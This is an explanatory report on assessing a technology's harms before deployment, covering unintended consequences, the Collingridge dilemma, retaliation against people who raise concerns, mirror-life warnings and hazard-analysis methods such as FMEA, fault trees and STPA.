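# Assessing the downsides of new technology in advance, and the cultures that discourage it

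## What does it mean to assess downsides in advance?

Downside assessment is a deliberate search, before a technology is widely deployed, for ways it could do harm. Car makers do this when they crash prototypes into a wall, and parliaments do it when they ask economists how a new machine will affect employment. The search may take an afternoon or several years. It produces a description of possible harms and some idea of how likely and how bad each would be, which people may then use or ignore.

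The subject also includes how organisations treat the people who look for downsides. An engineer who finds a fault late in a project brings bad news to colleagues who have invested money and reputation in it and often believe in it strongly. Some organisations welcome the news, but others punish the engineer, and their critics argue that this damages the technology the organisations meant to protect.

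Assessing a technology's downsides is a separate activity from regulating it. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews describes risk assessment as the applied science of anticipating how likely adverse consequences are, and risk management as the practice of reducing them as far as society supports. For example, an analyst might find that a delivery drone could strike an aircraft. That finding does not determine whether the maker should redesign the drone, a government should license the pilots, or everybody should accept the risk. A precautionary regime uses much the same analysis to decide whether the drone may fly at all, while ordinary risk management uses it to decide how many may fly and where. Andrews notes that some critics see no real difference between the two approaches because their analysis is so similar. Both approaches begin with that analysis, which a company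 can do even without a regulator.

Most downside assessment is what Andrews calls "fosight", working out what several plausible futures would mean. Andrews reserves "prediction" for picking out the single most likely future. An analyst who gives a harm a one in ten chance has not made a mistake if the harm never happens.

Assessing downsides differs from pessimism, which is an expectation that things will go badly, because an assessment can find that they won't. In 1946, for example, physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and they concluded that it would not. Nielsen (2026) recounts the episode in *Which Future?* and calls any optimism that refuses to acknowledge genuine threats "foolish".

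People also confuse assessing downsides with opposing the technology, and this confusion is harder to clear up, perhaps because some people who raise downsides do want the technology stopped. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, telling critics that to argue against AI is to argue against safer cars. Russell, a computer scientist who works on keeping AI under human control, asks in reply whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He writes that a safety culture that works consists of people pointing to possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. A critic's hostility to a technology is a good reason to check the claim carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the harm is real.

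### Unanticipated and unintended

Discussions of side effects usually start with a 1936 article by the American sociologist Robert Merton, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton asked why people who act with a clear purpose so often get results, good or bad, that they did not foresee. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, summarise his answer as three obstacles. The first is ignorance, which includes not knowing what one ought to find out. The second is error, such as assuming that what worked last time will work in a new situation. The third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else might follow. People in that state may know enough to foresee the harm, so a scheduled search for downsides is a direct remedy because it forces them to look.

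Later writers mostly replaced Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended", which lost the distinction between the two. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) explains that unanticipated effects are always unintended, because nobody can aim at a result they have not thought of. But many unintended effects are ones that somebody anticipated.

| | Foreseen | Not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
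| **Aimed at** | A painkiller relieves pain | Impossible |
| **Not aimed at** | The painkiller causes drowsiness, so the doctor tells the patient not to drive | The Castle Bravo bomb explodes with more than twice the expected force |

The painkiller example is Andrews's. Nielsen gives Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954, as an example of real surprise. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they believed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would stay inert. Instead, it turned into tritium, which fed the explosion. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people and killed a number that is still disputed.

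Andrews writes that futurists try to turn unintended and unanticipated effects into unintended but anticipated ones. In the table, this moves a harm from the bottom right to the bottom left. Anticipating the harm doesn't make it smaller, but the people in charge now know about it and have to decide whether to prevent it, accept it or warn others.

This is why the loose use of "unintended" matters. Parvin and Pollock argue that technologists now use "unintended consequences" for harms they could easily anticipate but regard as outside their specialism. They illustrate this with a composite of several conversations they have had. An enthusiast for "smart cities" describes a central traffic-control system that would clear a path for ambulances. His companion raises mass surveillance and the danger that one hack or breakdown would spread across the whole city. She also asks what good a faster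 ambulance does a patient who then waits for hours at the hospital. "Sure," he says with a shrug. "There are always unintended consequences." He later adds that the hospitals have a separate budget. If the city built the system and hackers brought it down, its officials could truthfully say that they never intended the harm, even though they had been warned of it.

Parvin and Pollock concede that the softer word lets critics discuss a harm without accusing anybody, but they think this advantage is outweighed because the word also excuses decision-makers. Accusing people, however, requires deciding who counts as having known, which is difficult. Do and colleagues count consequences that innovators "could have foreseen" as unintended, and that is a weaker standard than actually foreseeing them. After an accident, almost anything looks foreseeable. A note from a junior tester that reached the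 chief executive is much better evidence of what decision-makers knew than a commentator's later feeling that the danger was obvious.

### Missed warnings, false alarms and backlash

Anyone who has to respond to warnings can make two kinds of mistake. They can miss a warning, so that someone flags a harm in time but nobody with power acts on it. They can also respond to a false alarm by taking costly precautions against a harm that isn't real. Castle Bravo was neither, since no one had warned about the lithium-7. Nielsen groups it with asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases called CFCs, as dangers in nature that people understood too late. But he also remarks that the naysayers of the time "got little traction", and where that is true, the problem was that people didn't listen to them.

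False alarms are harder to identify. If a company spends heavily to guard against a danger and nothing happens, the danger may have been imaginary or the precaution may have worked, and an outside observer can't tell which. A risk can also be real without ever causing harm, just as fire insurance can be a sensible purchase for a house that never burns down. Calling something a false alarm therefore requires evidence that the harm could not have happened, or was far less likely than the warning implied.

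Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. A manager who acts on every worry will miss few real dangers but respond to many unreal ones. Courts and legislatures usually wait for evidence of harm instead. Andrews grants that this is practical, since it wastes less on insignificant concerns, but finds it morally and intellectually unsatisfying. Another problem with waiting is that by the time people know a technology's effects, the technology is hard to change. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma.

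In this report, backlash means a broad turn against a technology by the public, courts or governments, which observers can check for in bans, lawsuits, lost funding or refusal to use it. Everyday usage is looser. Do and colleagues, for instance, write of "fierce backlash" from a single group, the LGBTQ community, against software that predicted people's sexual orientation. Political scientists can be stricter. Zürn and Alter (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, require a movement that wants to return to an earlier social condition, uses extraordinary goals and tactics, and has entered mainstream public debate. Their definition suits the study of political movements, but it would exclude a steady run of ordinary lawsuits or millions of customers quietly ceasing to buy, either of which can end a technology's use.

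### What a penalty looks like

A culture that penalises people for raising downsides seldom has a rule against it. In mild cases the penalty is social, such as the traffic enthusiast's shrug, or colleagues who stop inviting the person who raises problems to a meeting. Parvin and Pollock borrow the word "killjoy" for the role that person ends up in.

Ridicule goes further, and outsiders can face it too. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to the scientists and public figures who had warned that AI could doom humanity. They came first among ten nominees in a public vote, with 27 per cent. ITIF (2016) named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in the announcement, though its president conceded that neither man was a Luddite. A doctoral student with the same worry has more to lose from ridicule than famous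 people, who can laugh off such a prize.

Penalties at work are easier to list, because lawmakers have had to list them. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, legal action, exclusion or other harm done to someone for raising a concern. Article 19 of the European Union's whistleblower directive (*Chapter VI Protection Measures*) lists fifteen forms of it, including ostracism, withheld promotion or training, a bad reference, refusal to renew a contract, reputational damage on social media, an informal industry-wide agreement never to hire the person again, and psychiatric or medical referral. The directive also provides for penalties against those who retaliate with vexatious lawsuits (Transparency International EU, 2024).

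That summary describes a right to report breaches of law, but many of the downsides that matter most involve no breach of law at the time. An employee who thinks a legal product will hurt people may therefore not be protected. Another problem with measuring culture by counting cases of retaliation is that if everyone expects punishment, nobody speaks up and there are no cases to count. Researchers call this withholding of concerns from people who could act on them "employee silence".

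### The claim in four links

Put together, these ideas make up a causal argument for protecting people who raise downsides. It has four links:

1. People can foresee some of a technology's harms before wide deployment.
2. Their organisations or peers penalise them for pointing those harms out.
3. So the harms go unspoken, and nobody fixes them.
4. When the harms surface, the backlash costs the technology more than early candour would have.

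In a hypothetical case, a company designs an electronic door lock for rented flats. A test engineer finds that the bolt jams shut when the battery overheats, so a fire in the hallway could trap the people inside. A mechanical override would cost three dollars a lock and delay the launch by two months. Her manager tells her that she is not a team player, moves her to packaging and promotes someone else. A colleague who sees the same jam a month later keeps it to himself, and the company sells 200,000 locks with no override. Two winters later, a fire kills a family, and the relatives' lawyers find the engineer's memo. Cities ban electronic locks from rented housing, including rival models that always had an override, and landlords go back to keys. The override would have cost the company $600,000 and delayed the launch, while the ban destroys the market for every maker.

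Any of the four links can fail on its own. The jam might have come from a reaction that no chemist had yet described, in which case even a very open company would have had no warning. The manager might have thanked the engineer. Or he might have punished her, but her colleague might have spoken up anyway and got the override installed. After the fire, the company might have settled with the relatives, fixed the lock and kept selling it to tenants who had forgotten the fire. Even if each link is likely to hold, the whole chain may not be. If each held in 70% of the cases where the earlier ones had held, all four would hold in about a quarter of cases.

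People also stay silent for reasons other than fear of punishment. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, who said that considering unintended consequences was important but rarely did it. The main barriers were the lack of any formal method and an academic system that rewards fast publication. A workplace can therefore miss harms without penalising anyone, though 20 interviews are too few to establish how common this is. Chief executives hold back too, although no manager can demote them. At an AI summit in India in 2026, Russell told NDTV that several heads of AI companies had privately admitted dangers to him, and that only Dario Amodei of Anthropic had stated them publicly. This is one man's account of private conversations, and it doesn't establish the executives' reasons.

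The claim about harm to the technology is the hardest to test, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Russell points out that the nuclear industry added about a tenth as much net capacity a year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Those figures fit the view that accidents do serious harm to a technology, but they can't show how much of the slowdown came from the accidents themselves and how much from earlier silence about the risks, or whether more candour would have prevented it.

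Some people in the technology business believe that talking openly about a technology's downsides is itself harmful. ITIF argued in 2016 that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and would erode support for AI research and adoption. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, made the same case more recently in an interview that Ma (2026) reported for *Fortune*. He said that people who warn of an AI apocalypse mean to help, but that their predictions will backfire. Huang has an obvious interest in the matter, and the fear that warnings would drive off investors now looks mistaken, since TechSpot, reporting similar remarks by Huang, described Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. But Nvidia's high share price doesn't show whether such warnings reduce public goodwill towards a technology.

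## Why look for harms before deployment?

The usual reason is the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control before its harms are known and harder to control by the time they are clear. A city council in 1905 could have kept cars out of the centre with a single vote, but its members had no way of knowing about smog. By 1970 the council knew about smog, but a ban would have been harder to pass because many voters drove to work.

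David Collingridge, a British researcher who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described a dilemma in *The social control of technology* (1980). While people can still control a new technology, they know too little about its social harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, controlling the technology is "costly and slow".

Collingridge thought that forecasts of social effects would stay unreliable, and he wanted people to choose technologies they could correct later instead of relying on better forecasts. By his standard, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly, and if finding and fixing it takes little money or effort. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this part of his work.

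Collingridge advised planners to prefer options with low fixed costs when they don't know what a mistake would cost to fix. Many small units also give them more room to change course than a few huge ones. He studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle, and found the same warning signs in them: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. An engineer can look for these features in a design without knowing what will eventually go wrong. Choosing more flexible options does mean that society gives up some economies of scale.

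Making a technology easy to correct helps only if somebody notices the mistake and has the power to act on it. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence. They also recall Collingridge's example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure. And people sometimes know more about harms early on than the dilemma suggests. The European Environment Agency has collected cases in which people flagged a harm decades before anyone acted.

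### Do late fixes always cost more?

Many software engineers hold a stricter version of the claim about late control, that a fault becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. A well-known chart from 1981 shows the cost rising a hundredfold during a large project, before customers receive the software.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested whether faults take longer to fix when they are found later, using 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded the stages at which each fault was introduced and removed. Faults that dated from before development took a median of 10 minutes to fix when inspectors caught them in the design, and 11 minutes when they surfaced in system testing near the end. For mistakes in the requirements (the statement of what the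 program must do), the median rose from 13 minutes to 33 at worst, but that rise was not statistically significant. The only statistically significant increase in the study was threefold.

Menzies and colleagues also looked for the evidence behind the old rule and traced nearly every citation to the 1981 book that contains the chart, or to related works. One later paper listed nine sources as studies of the effect, but only one used data from real projects, and several were fictitious examples.

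The study covers only work before delivery, and the projects were small. Half of them lasted about two months or less, and the typical team had six people. All the projects used the same development method, which the employer of two of the researchers promotes. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported that in large projects, fixing faults found after delivery costs more than a hundred times as much as fixing faults early, but they didn't supply the data.

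So late fixes don't always cost far more. But Collingridge's warning signs are also absent from a two-month project run by a small team. The maker of the jamming door lock described earlier could have changed a drawing in an afternoon before sale, but after selling 200,000 locks it would have to send a fitter to every flat.

### What early knowledge is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why irreversible decisions deserve special caution. Arrow and Fisher considered a natural area that somebody wants to develop. Development can't be undone if people later learn that the area was worth more than they thought, but a developer who waits can still build next year. Comparing only average costs with average benefits leaves out the value of being able to act on what people learn later. This holds even for a decision-maker who isn't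 averse to risk.

Suppose a product earns $10 million in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it is harmful and causes a loss of $150 million in the second. Testing is free but takes a whole period.

| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if harmful (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 20 | −130 | 5 |
| Test for one period, then deploy only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
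| Deploy now, and withdraw before the loss | 20 | 10 | 19 |
| Wait, but the test teaches nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the seller has learned nothing new by the second period. Deploying then would earn 10 against an average loss of 15, so the seller does not deploy and has gained nothing by waiting.

Testing beats irreversible deployment by 4, although it gives up a full period of income. But if the chance of harm were below about 7%, even a perfect test wouldn't be worth the delay. At 10%, a test is worth the delay only if it catches more than about 71% of harmful products, which a quick check that mostly reassures people would not do.

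In this example, being able to withdraw the product is worth more than perfect foresight. A seller who knew from the start whether the product was harmful would launch it only if it was safe, and would earn 18 on average. A seller who doesn't know but can withdraw it in time would earn 19, because even a harmful product brings in 10 before it does any damage. This illustrates Collingridge's case for correctability. The result depends on someone seeing the danger before the loss arrives and on customers giving the product back, and neither is a safe assumption once people have built their lives or businesses around the product.

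### Learning through use

If a test teaches nothing, waiting is worth 0 and deploying now is worth 5. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought this was often the case. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that people learn most of what they know about safety by using things and correcting their errors. Regulators who ban a technology until its makers prove it safe prevent the trials that would have shown how to make it safe. They also leave older dangers in place, since a new machine or medicine may replace something worse. Wildavsky did accept precautions where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

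The economist Joshua Gans has applied similar reasoning to AI. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, he argues that some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess without real deployment, so slowing down makes little sense. But he limits this argument to cases where people can undo the deployment or fix its harms later. Caution also has downsides. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

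Even when tests are useless, deploying now isn't always right. In the example, it is the better choice because the loss is 150. If the loss were above 200, the average result of deploying would be negative, and the seller would do better not to deploy.

A middle course is to release the product to a tenth of the customers first. Suppose that only real use reveals the harm, that the first period is long enough to reveal it, and that those early customers can't give the product up. If the product is safe, the seller earns 1 in the trial and 10 afterwards. If it is harmful, the seller earns 2 in all and loses 15, a tenth of the full loss. The average is 8.6, much better than deploying to everyone at once and nearly as good as a perfect laboratory test. Wildavsky's argument is strongest in cases like this, where use reveals what testing can't and a small trial can do only a little harm.

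The case for a small trial fails when the harm doesn't shrink with the trial. If releasing the product to a tenth of the customers still risked the full loss of 150, because the harm could spread on its own, the average result of the trial would be −4.9. The seller would learn something, but not enough to justify the risk.

### How fast to adopt a technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning from one product to a whole economy. In its model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so a planner who cares about the whole of society grows more confident in the new technology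 over time.

The planner should let a sector switch when the gain today is larger than the loss it risks today:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N stand for the quality of the old and new technologies, and α for how well the new one suits the sector, so the left side is the extra output from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. Their product is the current risk of getting stuck. The bracket is the loss from getting stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the damage δ exceeds the new technology's benefit. Both continue into the future, so the discount rate ρ and the two growth rates g_O and g_N also appear.

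As the estimated chance of disaster falls, more sectors should switch to the new technology, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if one is, and a 50% chance that a sector gets stuck with the new technology. If the damage is one to five times a sector's output, and the new technology grows at 2.6% a year against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance that one is coming only from 20% to about 8%.

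Faster progress calls for slower adoption when the damage would exceed the benefits. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because its benefits lie mostly in the future, a short delay loses little of them. If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

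These dates depend on the chosen numbers. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling a survey figure for existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser misuses. More important for Wildavsky's argument, they assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they concede that early adoption may help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, and they leave that for later work. Their model therefore gives a reason to go slowly when people learn about a danger simply as time passes, but it gives no guidance on dangers that only users will discover.

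### Safety that markets supply, and safety they don't

Looking for harms early may not be profitable for a company, even if it benefits society. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, distinguishes safety that markets supply from safety that they don't. Car buyers want to survive a crash, so a manufacturer can charge for better brakes. But few buyers will pay extra to protect strangers on another continent or people who haven't been born, so a company that spends money protecting them may simply have higher costs than its rivals.

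Markets don't supply all the safety customers would want. A tenant looking at an electronic lock can't see that its bolt will jam in a fire. Buyers reward safety when they can recognise it, or when a tester or insurer can recognise it for them.

Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion with their model. A firm that bears only part of the damage from a new technology adopts it too early, and the firms that move first may be in the sectors where society has most to lose. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax could correct this if it matched, sector by sector, the expected damage that firms don't bear. Since regulators would need a great deal of information to set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.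 Regulators would still need some idea of where harm is likely, so this policy also depends on assessing harms in advance.

### A warning before the technology existed

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things could take either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same set of forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. The worry is that the natural defences of people, animals and plants, which evolved against ordinary life, might not stop such a bacterium. If it escaped and multiplied, nobody could recall it.

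Scientists first raised the concern about mirror life in 1992, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). The 2024 group backed its warning with a long technical report that recommended a moratorium, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts. Some signatories had their own work at stake. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks, the *Guardian* reported at the time. She and her colleagues asked biologists to give up the goal of making mirror organisms, but not the study of individual mirror molecules, which may make useful medicines.

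The scientists who raised concerns about mirror life did so when stopping it would be least disruptive. Experts quoted by Ireland put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, so there was no product to withdraw and no industry to close. By contrast, when biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, they were already able to do them. The mirror life case also partly avoids Collingridge's dilemma, because general biology gave the scientists grounds for concern without anybody having to build it. Testing mirror life on a small scale would also be no safer than testing it on a large one.

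The drawback is that nobody may ever find out whether the warning was right, since the most direct test would be to create the hazard. In discussing extreme risks from AI, Nielsen points out that people who could describe a detailed route to catastrophe are sensibly reluctant to publish it. Outsiders then have to rely more than usual on specialists' judgement. In this case, some of the specialists were arguing against their own research plans, so self-interest is an unlikely explanation for the warning.

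Ireland reports that by July 2026 no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Formal policy has moved more slowly. In June 2026 some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). In November *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, was still explaining the basic facts so that governments could start from a shared understanding.

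Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to restrict. According to a United Nations University summary, the UN's scientific advisory board considers the risk from mirror molecules low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high, and it wants a policy in place well before such life becomes feasible. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from the science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, describes a Geneva panel at which GESDA adviser Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping rules that try to anticipate every danger. A ban on making a mirror organism would be narrow and would restrict little of today's research. But the UN board also warns that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so a ban on only this last step would leave less and less time for enforcement.

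## How do developers search a design for possible harms?

The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria reasoned from general biology because they had no organism to examine. Most developers have something more definite to study, such as a parts list, a plan or a finished product, and can choose a method that suits it. The most exact methods require detailed knowledge of how a system works, which people usually lack while the design is still cheap to change.

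### Going through the parts

Once a design has a parts list, a team can go down the list and work out what would happen if each part failed. Engineers call this failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. A failure mode is one way a part can fail. A valve, for instance, can stick open, stick shut or leak. In a long table, the team lists what might cause each failure, how it would affect the whole system, and proposed fixes for the worst entries.

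NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of two amplifiers working side by side, either of which can do the job alone. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The table shows the figures for one amplifier.

| Failure | Share of failures | Effect on the system | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open circuit | 90% | None, because the other amplifier carries on | 9 in 10,000 |
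| Short circuit | 5% | System fails | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| 28 other kinds | 5% | Uncertain, so the analyst assumes that the system fails | 0.5 in 10,000 |

The two harmful rows add up to 1 in 10,000 per amplifier, or 2 in 10,000 for the pair. An engineer who assumed that every amplifier failure was fatal would have calculated 20 in 10,000. The table also shows that preventing short circuits matters more than preventing open circuits, although open circuits are 18 times as common.

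Teams that lack good data on failure rates often use scores instead. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three numbers. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of a British radiotherapy centre, failing to take a requested image of the patient scored 4 on each scale, for a total of 64. Having no doctor available to outline the treatment area scored 3 for severity and 4 for frequency, but only 1 for detection because planning staff would notice the delay, so its total was 12. Multiplying the scores can hide a rare disaster. A failure that scored 10 for severity, 1 for frequency and 2 for detection would total only 20, far below the 64 for the missing image.

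Hospitals have compared these tables with the incidents that staff reported and found large gaps. The radiotherapy centre's analysis failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes a similar check on two antibiotics, in which the teams had identified the types of 13 of 22 reported incidents. Seven of the nine they missed were doses that patients never received. The teams' estimates of how often each failure happened also had little relation to how often staff reported it, though this may be partly because staff don't report every error. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, add that some hazard analysis methods have shown low reliability in health care, so a second team may produce a different list.

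FMEA also takes time that staff may not have. Over six months in a children's and adolescents' hospital service, staff proposed 19 topics and finished analyzing eight, according to *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*. Lack of time stopped seven of the others. Teams that finish may do little more than fill in the form, which NASA calls "mistaking form for substance" and considers completely futile.

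The method's main weakness is that it misses combinations of failures, because each row covers only one. If both amplifiers fail with an open circuit, the system stops working, but the table lists an open circuit in either one as harmless.

### Working backwards from an accident

A fault tree shows how causes can combine to produce an accident. The analyst writes the accident at the top of a page, asks what could directly cause it, repeats the question for each cause, and stops at events simple enough to have a known failure rate. The analyst joins causes with "AND" if they must all happen together, or with "OR" if any one is enough. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the technique in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman nuclear missile, as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) recount in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*.

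Starting from failure is practical because people will agree that a crash is a failure, even though they may disagree about whether an aircraft that flies fast but carries little is a success. NASA reports that the Minuteman analysts needed only three fault trees, one for each accident they wanted to prevent, for a complete overview of a very complex system.

For the electronic door lock described earlier, the accident at the top might be "tenants trapped by a fire". This would require both a fire in the hallway and a jammed bolt. The bolt could jam because the battery overheats or the motor breaks. If the mechanical override were added, it would have to fail too. Analysts look for the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the accident, and a set of only one or two events suggests that the design has little protection.

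If the events under an "AND" are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. But a hallway fire can overheat the battery and jam the bolt, so multiplying the chance of a fire by the chance that the bolt jams on an ordinary day would make the accident look far rarer than it is.

The same mistake can undermine backup equipment. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that 1 time in 1,000 something disables both at once, perhaps because the same technician has serviced them incorrectly. The chance of losing both becomes:

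0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 11 in 10,000, and ten of those come from the shared cause. The table gives the chances per 10,000 times the plant needs its backup pumps.

| Design | All pumps fail separately | Shared cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, shared cause overlooked | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two pumps, shared cause included | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Three pumps, same shared cause | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
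| Two pumps, shared cause half as likely | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Buying a third pump barely helps, but sending two different technicians might help a great deal. An analyst who left out the shared cause would understate the risk by a factor of 11 and recommend the wrong purchase.

Real analysts have made much larger errors of this kind. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that in the mid-1960s a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion a year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The commission rejected the estimates and traced much of the error to uncertainty about shared causes.

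Event trees run in the opposite direction, from a first fault to its possible outcomes. Suppose a plant's main pump stops once every ten years. The tree branches on whether the backup pumps start and, if they don't, on whether the operators restore cooling in time. If the backups fail 11 times in 10,000 and the operators then fail 1 time in 10, the plant suffers damage about once in 90,000 years. Each probability has to assume what has already happened on that branch. If bad maintenance has disabled the backup pumps and also left a misleading signal in the control room, the operators will probably fail more often than 1 time in 10.

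Large studies combine the two methods, using fault trees to work out the probabilities at each branch. According to NASA, an analysis of a machine like the Space Shuttle can include tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply this approach in full to nuclear power.

Neither kind of tree can include an event that nobody thought of. General Electric tried to calculate accident probabilities for military reactors in 1953 and gave up within months, partly because its staff could not imagine every path to failure. Bartel adds that the company's statisticians did not know the reactors and its engineers did not know the statistics.

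### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In their *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe how car ferries in Washington State came to a standstill because passengers could not drive their rental cars off. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, and the ferries' motion triggered it. No part of the cars had failed, so an engineer looking for broken parts would have found nothing wrong.

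Their more expensive example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut the engines down as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced brief false signals, as engineers expected, but nobody had told the software's designers to allow for them. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, and the software shut off the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface.

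Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding accidents like these. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, developed it from 2004. Analysts treat a system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software, that give commands and receive information back. The work has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
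2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the commands going down and the information coming back up.
3. Work out when each command could be dangerous.
4. Find out why a controller might give a dangerous command, or why the system might not carry out a safe one.

In the third step, analysts check each command for four kinds of problem. The table applies this check to the door lock's command to withdraw the bolt.

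| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | A tenant presses the exit button during a fire and nothing happens |
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | The door unlocks for a stranger |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The bolt starts to move a minute after the tenant presses the button |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The motor stops with the bolt half withdrawn |

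The analyst then turns each problem into a requirement, such as that the lock must open within two seconds of someone pressing the exit button. A team can do this before it has chosen a motor or written any software, because the analysis needs only one controller, one command and something to control. The team can therefore use STPA earlier than FMEA, when the maker can still change the design cheaply.

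Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. Since Leveson invented STPA, independent tests are especially useful.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared FMEA, fault trees and STPA in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. The students had to derive software safety requirements for a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. They were divided into three groups of seven, and each group used each method once, each time on a different system.

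| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most dangers but was also the slowest. Most of these students had no background in safety analysis, so experienced analysts might be quicker. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they measure how much each method contributed to the combined total, not the fraction of real dangers it caught. A danger that all three groups missed would not appear at all. Only one group used each method on each system, so a particularly able group could also have affected the result.

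STPA analysts consider the worst case and don't estimate how likely it is. They record a dangerous command even if the design already has a safeguard against it, because the safeguard may fail. Leaving out likelihood avoids false precision, but it gives little help to a manager who can make only three of 50 fixes and must choose among them. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the findings by how serious the losses would be, which still doesn't account for likelihood.

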